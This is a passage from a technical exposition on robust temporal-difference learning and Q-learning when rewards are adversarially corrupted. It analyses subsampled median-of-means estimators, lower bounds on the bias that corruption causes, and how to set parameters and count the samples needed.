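1. Keep every τ-th product, where τ = τ_mix log₂(6N/δ), rounded up. This leaves about n = N/τ products.
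2. Split them into L equal buckets, where L = 12ε′n + (256/7) log(N/δ), rounded up, and ε′ = ε + (32/(3n)) log(24/δ).
3. Average each bucket and return the median of the averages.

If N is at least 4Lτ, then with probability at least 1−δ the error is at most

Cσ₁ ( √ε + √( (τ/N) log(N/δ) ) ),

where C is a constant. Apart from the subsampling this is ordinary median of means, and the bound has the familiar form with N/τ samples in place of N.

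#### The coupling argument and the bucket formula

The proof first treats the n kept products as if they came from independent draws of the state. Bernstein's inequality then shows that, except with small probability, at most (3/2)ε′n of them are false. Each false product spoils at most one bucket, and L is at least 12ε′n, so at most an eighth of the buckets are spoiled.

By Chebyshev's inequality, a clean bucket's average is too high by more than the allowed error with probability at most 1/4. The median can be too high only if half of all buckets are. After subtracting the spoiled eighth, clean buckets that are too high must make up at least 3/8 of the total, when we expect at most 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality makes this excess of 1/8 exponentially unlikely in the number of buckets, and the term (256/7) log(N/δ) supplies enough buckets. (The number of clean buckets is itself random, so the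 proof applies Hoeffding separately to each possible number and adds up the probabilities.)

The same coupling argument as for Robust Async-Q then transfers the result to the real stream. Since τ contains log₂(6N/δ) mixing times, the kept states differ from their independent counterparts with probability at most

N × 2^(−log₂(6N/δ)) = δ/6.

When the two sequences agree, so do the estimates.

#### What RUMEM returns for the forager

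Suppose staying at the poor site always gives a reward of 1, staying at the rich site always gives 2, and moving always gives 0. The products are then 0.5, 2 and 0, with mean 0.571. The forager's position has a mixing time of one step, so with N = 1,000,000 and ε = δ = 0.01 the estimator keeps one product in 30, or about 33,300, and forms 5,671 buckets of 5 from them.

If we ignore sampling noise, the median of such averages is 0.5 without corruption. False rewards corrupt about 5 percent of the buckets. If they are all hugely positive, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the learner's weight is 3.82. If they are all hugely negative, the estimate stays at 0.5 and the weight is 3.18. The correct weight is 3.64, and making the false rewards even larger does not increase the error. In this example the small buckets cause a larger error than the adversary, because averages of 5 values are still skewed.

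#### Why ε must be below about 1/48

The condition N ≥ 4Lτ quietly limits ε. L is greater than 12εn, and n is at least N/τ, so

N ≥ 4Lτ > 4 × 12ε × (N/τ) × τ = 48εN.

This is possible only if ε is below 1/48, or about 2.1 percent. More data does not raise this limit, because N cancels. The proof of the main theorem assumes a stricter limit, ε ≤ 1/192, but neither limit appears in the theorem's statement.

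The condition requires at least four products per bucket, but the proof uses this only to control the error from rounding the bucket size down. Rounding down a number that is at least 1 removes at most half its value, so one product per bucket should be enough, which would raise the limit to almost 1/12. For independent data, de Juan and Mazuelas prove guarantees for median of means up to ε = 0.4 with a different number of buckets, so the 1/48 limit comes from the constants in this proof, not from the method itself.

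#### Is subsampling necessary?

RUMEM discards 29 of every 30 products in the example. In *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means*, Lovas and Tukora (2026) instead use all the data. They analyse median of means on consecutive blocks of a correlated sequence and allow an adversary to corrupt a small fraction of the blocks. Their assumptions about the tails and about how fast the dependence fades are weaker than Maity and Mitra's, but their bound is also weaker. With finite variance, their allowed error for a block of B samples shrinks as B^(−1/4), compared with B^(−1/2) for independent samples. Since contamination limits blocks to about 1/ε samples, this would give a bias of order ε^(1/4) instead of √ε.

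Consecutive blocks also have a disadvantage when neighbouring products are positively correlated, because block averages then vary more than averages of widely spaced products. A compromise might be to use all products but build each bucket from widely spaced ones. The buckets would then depend on one another, which neither analysis covers.

Lovas and Tukora credit Lerasle and Oliveira with an earlier coupling argument for estimators of the median-of-means type on dependent data.

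### The full algorithm

Robust-TD needs ε, τ_mix, r̄, ρ, the number of steps T and the step size below. During a burn-in of

T̄ = c₁ τ_mix log²(KT) steps, rounded up,

where c₁ is a constant, it records products and leaves the weights at θ₀. After that, at each step t, it does the following.

1. Run RUMEM on each of the K lists with δ = 1/(KT²), and collect the results in a vector b̂.
2. If the length of b̂ exceeds Gₜ + σ₁, replace b̂ with the zero vector.
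3. Set θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + α ( Aₜθₜ + b̂ ), where Aₜ comes from the newest step alone.

The threshold uses

Gₜ = C√K σ₁ ( √ε + 2 log(12KT³) √(τ_mix/t) ),

which is the guaranteed error of b̂. The true b has length at most r̄, because feature vectors have length at most 1, so the threshold rejects nothing as long as the guarantee holds. The learner needs it because the theorem bounds an average over all runs, and without a threshold even an extremely rare failure could make that average infinite. All the guarantees together fail with probability at most 1/T. With the threshold in place, failures then add only a term of order Kσ₁²/T to the average squared error of b̂.

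Subsampling affects only b̂. Every step still contributes Aₜ, so Robust-TD uses more of the stream than the version of Robust Async-Q that skips steps altogether. To handle the correlation in Aₜ, the proof compares the current weights with the weights one mixing time earlier, which are close to the current weights and almost independent of the current Aₜ.

The burn-in grows logarithmically with T, but the constants are large. For the coin-tossing forager with T = 10,000,000 and ε = 0.01, RUMEM's condition N ≥ 4Lτ first holds after about 3.4 million steps, a third of the run.

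### The main theorem, and why its error is of order ε

Let Σ be the long-run average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ and let ω be its smallest eigenvalue. Let σ be the largest of σ₁ and the lengths of θ* and θ₀. The step size is

α = 4 log T/(ω(1−γ)T),

and T must be at least of order τ′ log T/(ω²(1−γ)²), as well as longer than the burn-in plus τ′. Here τ′ is the number of steps after which the average of Aₜ is within α of A, whatever the starting point. Then, ignoring constants and logarithms, the average of ‖θ_T − θ*‖² is at most

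τ̄σ²G/T + εσ₁²G, where G = K/(ω²(1−γ)²)

and τ̄ is the larger of τ_mix and τ′.

The corruption term is of order ε, while the bounds for Q-learning contain √ε. There is no conflict, because this theorem bounds the squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical distance of

σ₁ √(Kε) / ( ω(1−γ) ).

At ε = 0.01, the squared error contains a factor of 0.01, so the error contains a factor of 0.1. Similarly, the 1/T in the first term corresponds to the usual 1/√T rate for the error.

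A short calculation explains the form of the corruption term. Suppose b̂ settles at a distance e from b, and let x be the resulting error in the weights. Then −Ax equals the error in b̂. For any x, the fixed-policy update satisfies xᵀ(−A)x ≥ (1−γ)xᵀΣx, a fact that Lee and Orabona also use. Therefore

(1−γ) ω‖x‖² ≤ (1−γ) xᵀΣx ≤ xᵀ(−A)x ≤ ‖x‖e,

and the weights are off by at most e/(ω(1−γ)). This corresponds to the bound b/(1−γ) for a table, with an extra factor for the features. Setting e = Cσ₁√(Kε) gives the corruption term.

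### The cost of more features

The factor √K comes from estimating b one component at a time. If each of K components is off by Cσ₁√ε, the vector is off by √K times as much. But feature vectors have length at most 1, so the second moments of the products for different features add up to at most 2σ₁². Since the error of median of means is proportional to the standard deviation of the list it is applied to, the squared errors of all components should add up to order σ₁²ε, whatever K is. The proof instead bounds each list's variance by 2σ₁². A sharper analysis should therefore remove K from G without changing the estimator.

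Even then, the bound would get worse with more features, because ω shrinks as their number grows. The K eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared length of the feature vectors, which is at most 1, so ω is at most 1/K. (*Improved Berry-Esseen bounds for multivariate nonlinear statistics in convex distance* (2026) uses the same argument in reverse to show that the feature vectors must get longer if ω is to stay fixed.) So G is at least K³/(1−γ)². Maity and Mitra's simulations use 10 features and γ = 0.5, for which √G is at least 63. Yet the errors they measure settle near zero, which suggests that the bound is far from tight there.

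#### What a small ω means

If the features are tabular, with one indicator per state, ω is the share of time spent in the least visited state. Maity and Mitra suggest that a small ω helps the adversary because the least visited state then supplies little data, but they have no lower bound to support the factor 1/ω².

Redundant features also make ω small, even when every state is common. With one indicator per site, the coin-tossing forager has ω = 3/7. Suppose the features are instead (0.6, 0.6) for the poor site and (0.7, 0.6) for the rich site. They can represent exactly the same values, but the two feature columns are nearly identical, so ω falls to 0.0011. The bound on the corruption bias grows by a factor of almost 380, although the sites, the data and the attack have not changed.

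Much of this increase affects the weights, not the values. When two features are nearly identical, one weight can be too high and the other too low, but the errors mostly cancel in φ(s)ᵀθ. The inequality above also bounds the root-mean-square error in the values by e/(√ω(1−γ)), which is about 19 times as large for the second set of features. If only the values matter, the theorem's bound on the weights can be far too pessimistic.

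#### Sparse features

A more practical problem arises when each feature is zero in most states. With plenty of data, RUMEM puts about 1/(12ε) products in each bucket, which is 8 at ε = 0.01. If the features are indicators for 13 equally common states, a bucket of 8 has no sample from a given state with probability (12/13)⁸, or about 53 percent. More than half the bucket averages for each feature are then 0, so b̂ and the estimated value of every state are 0, whatever the rewards are and even if none are corrupted.

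The theorem permits this because its allowed error exceeds the components of b. The same problem occurs when a robust mean fails to reflect a rare payoff, except that here the rewards can be ordinary. Robust-TD seems better suited to dense features, which are nonzero in most states.

### Comparison with ordinary TD(0) on clean data

Maity and Mitra describe their bound with ε = 0 as consistent with earlier results for ordinary TD(0). Its dependence on T, ω, γ and the mixing time does match those results, but it has an extra factor K. Two papers from 2026 have since improved the known results for ordinary TD(0).

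Lee and Orabona study a single stream and average the weights over the run. Their step size requires the mixing time but not ω, and their bound is automatically the better of a slow rate without ω and a fast rate with it. Kobeissi and Berthier (2026), in *Fast and Robust Convergence Rate for TD(0) with Linear Function Approximation*, assume independent samples. They obtain the fast rate with no dependence on ω, which researchers had widely believed impossible, and show that the bound is sharp up to a factor of 11. (In both titles "robust" refers to small ω and not to false rewards.)

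The table gives bounds on the squared error, ignoring logarithms and the sizes of rewards and weights. Here τ is the mixing time. The bound for Lee and Orabona's weights follows from their result for the values.

| | Data | Needs ω for its step size | Squared error in values | Squared error in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-TD at ε = 0 | One stream | Yes | τK/(ω²(1−γ)²T) | τK/(ω²(1−γ)²T) |
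| Lee and Orabona | One stream | No | Smaller of τ/((1−γ)√T) and τ²/(ω(1−γ)²T) | τ²/(ω²(1−γ)²T) |
| Kobeissi and Berthier | Independent | No | K/((1−γ)²T) | Not stated |

The factor 1/ω² in Robust-TD is probably unavoidable when estimating the weights, since Kobeissi and Berthier cite a lower bound that scales the same way. For estimating the values, Robust-TD's guarantee is now clearly weaker than the ordinary algorithm's, which does not include this factor when samples are independent. With the near-duplicate features above, the factor is about 770,000.

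Needing to know ω is another limitation, because ω depends on how often the policy visits each state, which a learner rarely knows in advance. It may be possible to combine the robust b̂ with averaged weights and a step size that doesn't use ω. This would presumably reduce the statistical error, but the corruption bias would still depend on how errors in b̂ affect the solution of Aθ + b = 0.

### Why the proof does not carry over to Q-learning

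Q-learning can also use features, with a vector φ(s, a) for each state-action pair. The reward still enters the update only through its product with the features, so the learner could estimate b robustly as before. But the update also uses the value of the best next action, and which action looks best depends on the current weights θ. The matrix A therefore changes with θ, and Aθ + b is no longer linear in θ.

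For a fixed policy, two facts guarantee a unique θ* that attracts the weights. First, the policy's Bellman update shrinks the distance between value estimates when each state is weighted by the share of time the policy spends there. Second, replacing values with the closest ones the features can represent does not increase this distance. The Bellman optimality operator instead shrinks the largest error over all entries, which is enough when the values are stored in a table. But fitting the values with features can increase the largest error, so applying the operator and then fitting need not be a contraction.

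As a result, the weights may have no single target to converge to. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (2025) notes that the equation for the weights may have no solution, and *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) reports that Mehta and Meyn constructed examples with several solutions. The best recent guarantees are correspondingly weak. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the weights approach a bounded set, but not that they approach a single point. Their proof assumes that the behaviour policy favours actions with higher estimated values in a specific way.

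All of this is true with clean rewards. A robust b̂ would keep false rewards from changing the equation much, but a small change in b can be shown to cause a small change in the solution only if the equation has a unique, stable solution. Maity and Mitra left the extension to Q-learning as future work, and their later Q-learning algorithms, described in the previous sections, all use tables.

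## Know the best accuracy any method can reach

Every error bound for heavy-tailed rewards in the previous sections contains a corruption bias of order √ε, which more data does not remove. A lower bound settles whether a better algorithm could avoid this bias, by showing that every possible method must make an error of at least a certain size.

### Two worlds with the same data

In a decision process with one state and one action, the action value is μ/(1−γ), so the learner only has to estimate the mean reward μ. In world A the genuine reward is always 0. In world B it is σ/√ε with probability ε and otherwise 0, so its mean is σ√ε and its variance is just under σ². With σ = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, a Huber adversary can do the following.

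| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reward | Always 0 | 10 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 |
| False reward, when the coin allows one | 10 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0 | Always 0 |
| Observed reward | 10 with probability 0.0099, otherwise 0 | 10 with probability 0.0099, otherwise 0 |
| True mean reward | 0 | 0.1 |
| True action value | 0 | 1 |

The observed rewards have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner's estimate does too. Every estimate is at least 0.5 away from 0 or from 1 (or both), so in at least one world the learner errs by 0.5 or more with probability at least 1/2. This holds for any number of rewards, even if the learner knows σ, ε and the complete description of both worlds.

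A trimmed mean with the usual settings returns 0 in both worlds, which is correct in A but off by 1 in B. In B, the adversary erases only one payoff in a hundred, but the learner can't rule out that all the payoffs it sees are false.

Payoffs of opposite signs make the bound twice as large. Let the payoff be positive in one world and negative in the other, each with probability ε/(1−ε), and let the adversary always report the payoff from the other world. The learner then sees both payoffs equally often, and it must err by at least

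σ√(ε/(1−2ε)) / (1−γ)

in one of the worlds, which is 1.01 for the same numbers. This bound grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2, where estimation becomes impossible.

The example needs a small change for the strong adversary from the 2024 analysis. At ε = 0.01, this adversary cannot corrupt any of the first 99 rounds, and a single payoff in those rounds would reveal world B. If payoffs instead occur with probability ε/10, then about nine times in ten the adversary can replace every payoff in B with 0 without exceeding its cap, and the learner sees only zeros in both worlds. The gap between the values shrinks to about a third of its earlier size but is still of order σ√ε/(1−γ).

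### The published bounds and what they match

For Q-learning, Maity and Mitra prove in their 2026 paper on asynchronous sampling that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any estimator, some decision process and adversary give

‖Q̂ − Q*‖ ≥ cσ̄√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/4.

The proof also uses one state and one action. With probability ε/(4(1−ε)), the genuine reward is σ̄/√ε in one world and −σ̄/√ε in the other. Otherwise it is 0. The adversary adds payoffs of both signs until each has probability ε/2 in both worlds. This gives c = 1/8, or an error of 0.125 for the numbers above, so the simpler example in the table gives a bound four times as large. The probability of 1/4 can also be raised to 1/2, because it comes from a general inequality for distributions that may differ, and these are identical.

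The lower bound holds even when the learner observes every state-action pair at every step, so uneven visits are not the cause of the error. It is also more informative because it uses Huber's adversary. Strong contamination is harder for an estimator to handle, as *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) notes, so a lower bound that relied on it would leave open whether an estimator could do better under milder corruption.

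For policy evaluation, the 2025 lower bound of Maity and Mitra has the same form. With one indicator feature per state and independent samples, every estimator V̂ of the value vector V has, in some problem,

‖V̂ − V‖₂ ≥ cρ√ε/(1−γ) with probability at least 1/2,

where ρ bounds the standard deviation of the rewards and ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector.

The next table compares the lower bounds with the corruption bias in each upper bound. For Robust-TD, the table gives the square root of the bound on the squared error.

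| Algorithm | Corruption bias in the upper bound | Factors the lower bound matches | Factors it does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 synchronous algorithm, finite variance | r̄√ε/(1−γ) | √ε and 1/(1−γ) | r̄, if mean rewards are larger than their standard deviations |
| Robust Async-Q | σ̄√ε/(λ_min(1−γ)) | σ̄, √ε and 1/(1−γ) | 1/λ_min |
| BR-Async-Q, only rewards corrupted | σ̄√ε/(1−γ) | All | None |
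| Robust-TD | σ₁√(Kε)/(ω(1−γ)) | √ε, 1/(1−γ) and the reward noise in σ₁ | √K, 1/ω and the mean rewards in σ₁ |

The upper and lower bounds match only up to constant factors. The lower bound with opposite payoffs has a constant of about 1, while the constant C in the proved upper bounds is between about 35 and 100. An algorithm that is "near-optimal" in this sense can therefore have a guarantee many times worse than the best possible one.

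#### How much of the factor 1/ω is real?

Extending the example to m states supports part of the factor 1/ω² in the squared error of Robust-TD. Suppose every state has the rare payoff in world B. The mean rewards in the two worlds then differ by σ√ε in every state, so the values differ by σ√ε/(1−γ) in every state, whatever the transitions are. The difference between the two value vectors is therefore √m times as long as with one state.

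If the policy visits all states equally often, ω = 1/m, so any learner errs by at least

σ√ε / (2√ω(1−γ)).

The squared error must therefore contain at least one factor of 1/ω in this case, because the error adds up over many states, none of which is rare. No lower bound yet supports Maity and Mitra's explanation that a rarely visited state favours the adversary.

#### False next states

Corrupted next states also give BR-Async-Q a bias of order σ̃ε_Y/(1−γ)². Maity and Mitra prove no lower bound for this bias, but the earlier example, with a good state that pays 1 per step and a worthless state the learner can never leave, provides one. In world A the good state always leads back to itself, and in world B it leads to the worthless state with probability ε_Y/(1−ε_Y). Whenever the adversary can corrupt the next state, it reports the worthless state in A and the good state in B. The learner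 therefore sees the worthless state reported with probability ε_Y in both worlds.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_Y = 0.01, the good state is worth 10 in A and 9.17 in B, so every learner's estimate is off by at least 0.42 in one of them. As before, the gap between the two values is about γε_Y/(1−γ)² when ε_Y is well below 1−γ. So no method can avoid either factor of 1/(1−γ), at least when transitions arrive as separate records.

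### Better rates for better-behaved rewards

In world B the payoff is as large as the variance allows. By Chebyshev's inequality, a share ε of the genuine rewards can lie at most about σ/√ε from the mean. Hiding or faking that share shifts the mean by

ε × σ/√ε = σ√ε.

The same calculation works for other assumptions about the rewards. The unavoidable error is roughly ε times the greatest distance from the mean at which a fraction ε of genuine rewards can lie. If the assumptions rule out large genuine rewards, this distance is shorter, so the unavoidable error is smaller.

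#### Rewards without noise

If every genuine reward for a state-action pair is the same, the distance is 0. Maity and Mitra explain that the median then recovers R(s, a) exactly once most of the pair's rewards are genuine, and the learner can continue as in ordinary Q-learning with no corruption bias. This is consistent with their lower bound, which is proportional to σ̄.

When ε is small, a pair needs few rewards before a false majority becomes very unlikely. At ε = 0.01, the chance that at least five of a pair's first nine rewards are false is about one in 80 million. At ε = 0.4, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 690 rewards are enough to bring the chance of a false majority below one in a million. The five-state attack that reversed a Q-learner's preference between left and right used noise-free rewards, so a learner that takes medians would be immune to it, however large the false rewards.

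The exception does not cover every problem with a deterministic reward rule. Suppose the forager receives 1 for arriving at the rich site and 0 otherwise. The reward for "poor, move" is 1 three quarters of the time, so its mean is 0.75 but its median is 1. The learner can still recover the mean if the reported next states are correct. It keeps a separate list of rewards for each next state, takes the median of each list, and averages the medians, weighted by how often each next state occurs.

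#### Rewards in a known range

If genuine rewards lie in a known interval [a, b] of width W, no genuine reward can be further than W from the mean, and the unavoidable error is of order εW. An earlier section showed that clipping to the interval achieves this order. Maity and Mitra give a formal version for Huber contamination: with M samples and probability at least 1−δ, the error is at most a constant times

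W ( ε + √(log(8/δ)/M) ).

For this case it is even possible to find the exact optimum. Let the genuine reward always be a in world A, and let it be b with probability ε/(1−ε) and otherwise a in world B. If the adversary always reports b in A and a in B, the data look the same, and the means differ by εW/(1−ε). Every learner must therefore err by at least half of that. With unlimited data, the learner can achieve exactly this error. If m is the average of the clipped rewards, it returns

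( m − ε(a+b)/2 ) / (1−ε).

This formula assumes that the false rewards average to the middle of the interval. Their actual average can differ from the middle by at most W/2, so the error is at most εW/(2(1−ε)). The error of plain clipping can be twice as large when the true mean is at one end of the interval.

#### The 2024 conjecture

Maity and Mitra (2024) conjecture that a corruption bias of order r̄√ε/(1−γ) is unavoidable even when rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄. They reduce the problem to one state and one action, as above, and cite the lower bound of order σ√ε for estimating a mean from rewards with variance σ². Since rewards in this range have variance at most r̄², they replace σ with r̄.

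That last step fails when r̄ is fixed and ε is small. The lower bound for variance r̄² requires genuine rewards of about r̄/√ε, which is ten times the allowed maximum when ε = 0.01. If genuine rewards must stay within r̄, σ can be at most about r̄√ε, and the lower bound σ√ε is then only about r̄ε. Clipping rewards to the known range gives a bias of at most 2r̄ε/(1−γ), which is also of order r̄ε.

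So the conjecture is false for bounded rewards with a known bound, where the order ε in the paper's abstract is correct. It is true for the heavy-tailed rewards that the paper treats later, as the 2026 lower bound confirms.

#### Lighter tails

For sub-Gaussian rewards, a share ε can lie at most a distance of order σ√log(1/ε) from the mean. The error is then of order

σε√log(1/ε),

the rate already given for the trimmed mean of Lugosi and Mendelson. If the rewards are known to be exactly Gaussian, the logarithm disappears. Two Gaussian distributions with standard deviation σ can be made to look the same at ε = 0.01 only if their means differ by at most 0.0253σ, so the unavoidable error is half of this, 0.0127σ. The median's largest bias is exactly the same, so no method can beat it here.

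The following table sets σ = 1 and omits constant factors. It lists errors in the mean reward, so the errors in the action values can be 1/(1−γ) times as large.

| What is known about genuine rewards | Best possible order | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | Estimator that achieves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | Median |
| Gaussian | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Median |
| In a known range of width W = 4 | εW | 0.04 | 0.0004 | Clipping |
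| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 | Trimmed mean |
| Finite variance only | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 | Trimmed mean or median of means |

Cleaning up the data helps least when we know only that the variance is finite. In that case, reducing corruption a hundredfold reduces the error only tenfold.

The learner cannot use corrupted data to check which row applies. World A has no noise, but its data look the same as world B's. The trimmed mean may well have a small error on light-tailed rewards, but a user can guarantee that error only if they know from another source that the tails are light.

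### From value errors to worse decisions

In the one-state example, the value error doesn't affect behaviour because there is only one action. Errors affect decisions when they change which action has the largest Q-value.

Suppose every entry of the learner's table is within e of Q*, and the learner follows the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry. If the best action's Q* value in a state is more than 2e above every other action's, that action also has the largest entry in the table, because its entry is at most e too low and the others are at most e too high. If this is true in every state, the greedy policy is optimal.

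Otherwise, the learner may choose an action whose optimal value is up to 2e below the best. It can make such a mistake again at every later step. If L is the largest loss from any starting state, then

L ≤ 2e + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2e/(1−γ).

With e = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the greedy policy is optimal if the best action's value exceeds the next best action's by more than 1 in every state. The loss is at most 10 whether or not this condition holds.

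This bound is too pessimistic for corrupted rewards. If each estimated mean reward is within b of the truth, e can be as large as b/(1−γ), which would allow a loss of 2b/(1−γ)². But suppose the reward estimates have settled and the table has converged to the optimal values for them. For any fixed policy, an error of b in the rewards changes the value by at most b/(1−γ). The estimates can therefore make the learned policy look better than it is by at most b/(1−γ), and the truly optimal policy look worse by at most the same amount. The learned policy is the best one under the estimated rewards, so

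L ≤ 2b/(1−γ).

The two bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ) because the general bound allows for the worst combination of errors, while the errors in a converged table are consistent with one another.

For the forager, with γ = 0.8, the two tests give very different limits. The closest decision is at the poor site, where moving is worth 7.5 and staying once is worth 7. This gap of 0.5 means the first test requires e below 0.25, and hence b below 0.05. If b is about σ√ε with σ = 1, ε must be below 1/400. For the second test, the least harmful mistake is to stay at the poor site forever, which loses 2.5 in value, so the learned policy must be optimal if 2b/(1−γ) = 10b is below 2.5. This allows b up to 0.25, or ε up to 1/16. The limit on b is exact, because if the reward estimates are 0.25 too high for staying at the poor site and 0.25 too low for moving and for staying at the rich site, staying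 at the poor site and moving have equal estimated values.

Some loss is unavoidable, however. In the one-state example, we can add a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.05, and let the original action's mean reward be 0 in world A and 0.1 in world B. The safe action is then better by 0.05 per step in A and worse by 0.05 per step in B. Because the data are identical in both worlds, a learner that commits to one action must choose wrongly with probability at least 1/2 in one of them, and a wrong choice loses 0.05/(1−γ) = 0.5. In general, this loss is σ√ε/(2(1−γ)). An estimator with b = σ√ε would limit the loss to four times this amount, so the bound of 2b/(1−γ) has the right dependence on ε and γ.

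When rewards lie in a known range, the same construction gives an unavoidable loss of order εW per step. This agrees with a result for bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions in a single state. Maity and Mitra report that Kapoor and colleagues (2019) proved that the total loss over T rounds is at least of order εT when each reward is corrupted with probability ε.

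## Set the parameters, count the samples and test the learner

If 1 percent of rewards are corrupted and all we know about the genuine rewards is that their variance is finite, no method can guarantee an estimate of a mean reward with an error much less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Getting close to that limit requires sensible parameter settings and a lot of data.

### What someone has to supply

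Robust Async-Q, the algorithm for a single stream of experience, needs the following settings besides the length of the run.

| Setting | What it controls | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | How much the trimmed mean trims | False rewards can get past the cut-offs | More bias on skewed rewards, and longer lists needed |
| δ | The permitted chance of failure | Slightly more data needed | A weaker guarantee |
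| R̄ and σ̄ | The threshold on reward estimates | Good estimates become 0 | More damage when the estimator fails |
| λ_min | Burn-in, threshold and step size | Long burn-in, noisier updates | Rare pairs barely learn |
| Mixing time | How many steps the learner skips | The kept steps are still dependent | The learner discards useful data |

The learner can't work out ε from the rewards alone, because the same data can come from a clean source or a corrupted one. Someone has to check a random sample of rewards against a trusted source. If 300 checked rewards are all genuine, ε is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks. An attacker who knows which rewards will be checked can pass any audit. The learner can tolerate a moderate underestimate of ε, though. If ε is set to 0.01, the trimmed mean for Huber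 contamination trims at least 12 percent at each end, so the cut-offs stay within the range of the genuine rewards until nearly 12 percent of a state-action pair's rewards are false.

A small δ requires few extra samples because the sample count depends on δ only through logarithms. But δ must be fixed in advance. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a result by Devroye and colleagues that a mean estimator with this kind of guarantee must be given δ beforehand, even on clean data.

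A rough guess at the reward scale will do. With ε = 0.01 and the constant C = 100, the threshold is at least 10σ̄ + σ̃. If both bounds are set to the same number s, the learner rejects an accurate estimate only if it exceeds 11s. At ε = 0.001, this limit falls to about 4s. If nobody can guess the scale, the reward-agnostic variant uses tᵖ instead, and Maity and Mitra recommend a p between 5 and 10. Their bound contains the factor √p × σ̃^(1/(2p)), which is smallest at p = log σ̃, or about 7 when σ̃ is 1,000. However, p = 1 is usually enough, as explained earlier.

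A user can estimate λ_min by counting visits. Maity and Mitra point out that these frequencies converge to the right values, but that there seems to be no finite-time guarantee for a learner that uses them, even for ordinary Q-learning. An underestimate is safer than an overestimate. The step size is log T/(λ_min(1−γ)T), so if the supplied value is k times too large, the bound on the remaining share of the starting error rises from 1/T to T^(−1/k). After a million steps, the bound is 6 percent for k = 5 and 25 percent for k = 10. A value five times too small makes the step five times as large, which roughly doubles the noise. The burn-in doesn't need λ_min if the learner waits until each pair's list is long enough.

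Maity and Mitra refer to existing methods for estimating the mixing time from a single trajectory. Underestimating it is probably less harmful than the theorem suggests, because the genuine rewards on each list are independent whatever the spacing.

### How many visits each pair needs

Under Huber contamination, Maity and Mitra run the trimmed mean with the inflated corruption fraction (3/2)ε′ and half the failure probability. Inserting both into the formula for the trimming level gives

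ζ = 12ε + [ 128 log(4/δ₁) + 24 log(8/δ₁) ] / M,

where M is the number of rewards on the list. The cut-offs are in the right order only if ζ is below 1/2. Even with unlimited data this requires 12ε < 1/2, so ε must be below 1/24, or about 4.2 percent. With a finite list it also requires

M > [ 128 log(4/δ₁) + 24 log(8/δ₁) ] / (1/2 − 12ε).

A run of one million steps with δ = 0.05 gives δ₁ = δ/(4T) = 1.25 × 10⁻⁸. The two logarithms are 19.6 and 20.3, and the numerator is about 2,993. At ε = 0.01, the minimum is 2,993/0.38, or about 7,900 visits to each pair.

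The burn-in is much too short for this. It ends when the rarest pair has had (104/3) × log(8SAT/δ₁) visits on average. With 250 pairs, that is about 1,370 visits, roughly a sixth of what the cut-offs need. The theorem's stated conditions don't exclude lists this short, because the only explicit requirement on the length of a list is δ₁ ≥ 8e^(−M/2), which a list of 41 rewards satisfies.

If the learner visits all 250 pairs equally often, each list has 4,000 rewards after a million steps, which is too few for the estimator to be usable. The run would need about 2.04 million steps.

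At the minimum of 7,900 visits, the two cut-offs meet in the middle, so the estimate is just the median of half the data. The trimming level falls to 0.15 only after about 100,000 visits. The next table shows how the supplied ε affects the wait and the eventual bias. Its last column assumes exponentially distributed rewards with mean 1, no corruption and unlimited data.

| Supplied ε | Minimum visits per pair | Share trimmed at each end eventually | Estimate of a mean of 1 |
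|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6,100 | 1.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 6,800 | 6% | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 7,900 | 12% | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 11,500 | 24% | 0.79 |
| 0.03 | 21,400 | 36% | 0.73 |
| 0.04 | 150,000 | 48% | 0.69 |

A cautious overestimate of ε therefore requires many more samples once it exceeds about 0.02. But lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the minimum number of samples at ε = 0.01 by only 23 percent.

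An implementation can break these conditions without raising an error. In their paper on batching, Maity and Mitra write the clipping step as min(max(x, a), b), where a and b are the lower and upper cut-offs. If a is larger than b, this equals b for every x. At ζ = 0.7, for example, the trimmed mean would return the 30th percentile of the first half of the list, whatever the second half contained. Code should check that a ≤ b before clipping.

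### What a constant of 100 means

The error bound for the reward estimate is Cσ(√ε + √(log(8/δ₁)/M)). Maity and Mitra state that C ≈ 100 is large enough for Huber contamination and use this value in their experiments. With C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the corruption term Cσ√ε alone is 100 × 0.1 = 10 standard deviations.

In the smallest test environment, this guarantee is too loose to be informative about an actual run. Mean rewards lie between 0 and 10, the reward variance is at most 10 and γ = 0.7. No true action value exceeds 33, so a table of zeros would be off by at most 33, while the guarantee allows an error from corruption of 10 × 3.16/0.3, or about 105.

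Some of the looseness comes from converting one form of the bound into another. Lugosi and Mendelson also prove an explicit bound of 10σ√ζ, which is about 3.5σ at ζ = 0.12. The plain median still has a better guarantee. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality shows that, under Huber contamination with ε = 0.01 and unlimited data, the median is always within 1.01σ of the mean. The explicit bound for the trimmed mean drops below σ only when ε is under 1/1,200, and the bound with C = 100 only when ε is under 1/10,000.

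So the theorems describe how the error grows with ε and shrinks with data, but they are not suitable as error bars. A simulation gives a more useful figure. With exponential rewards, ε = 0.01 and plenty of data, false rewards cause an error of at most about 0.12σ in the trimmed mean, which is about 80 times smaller than 10σ. Users can repeat this calculation with rewards that resemble their own, although its accuracy depends on how close the resemblance is.

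### Memory and computation

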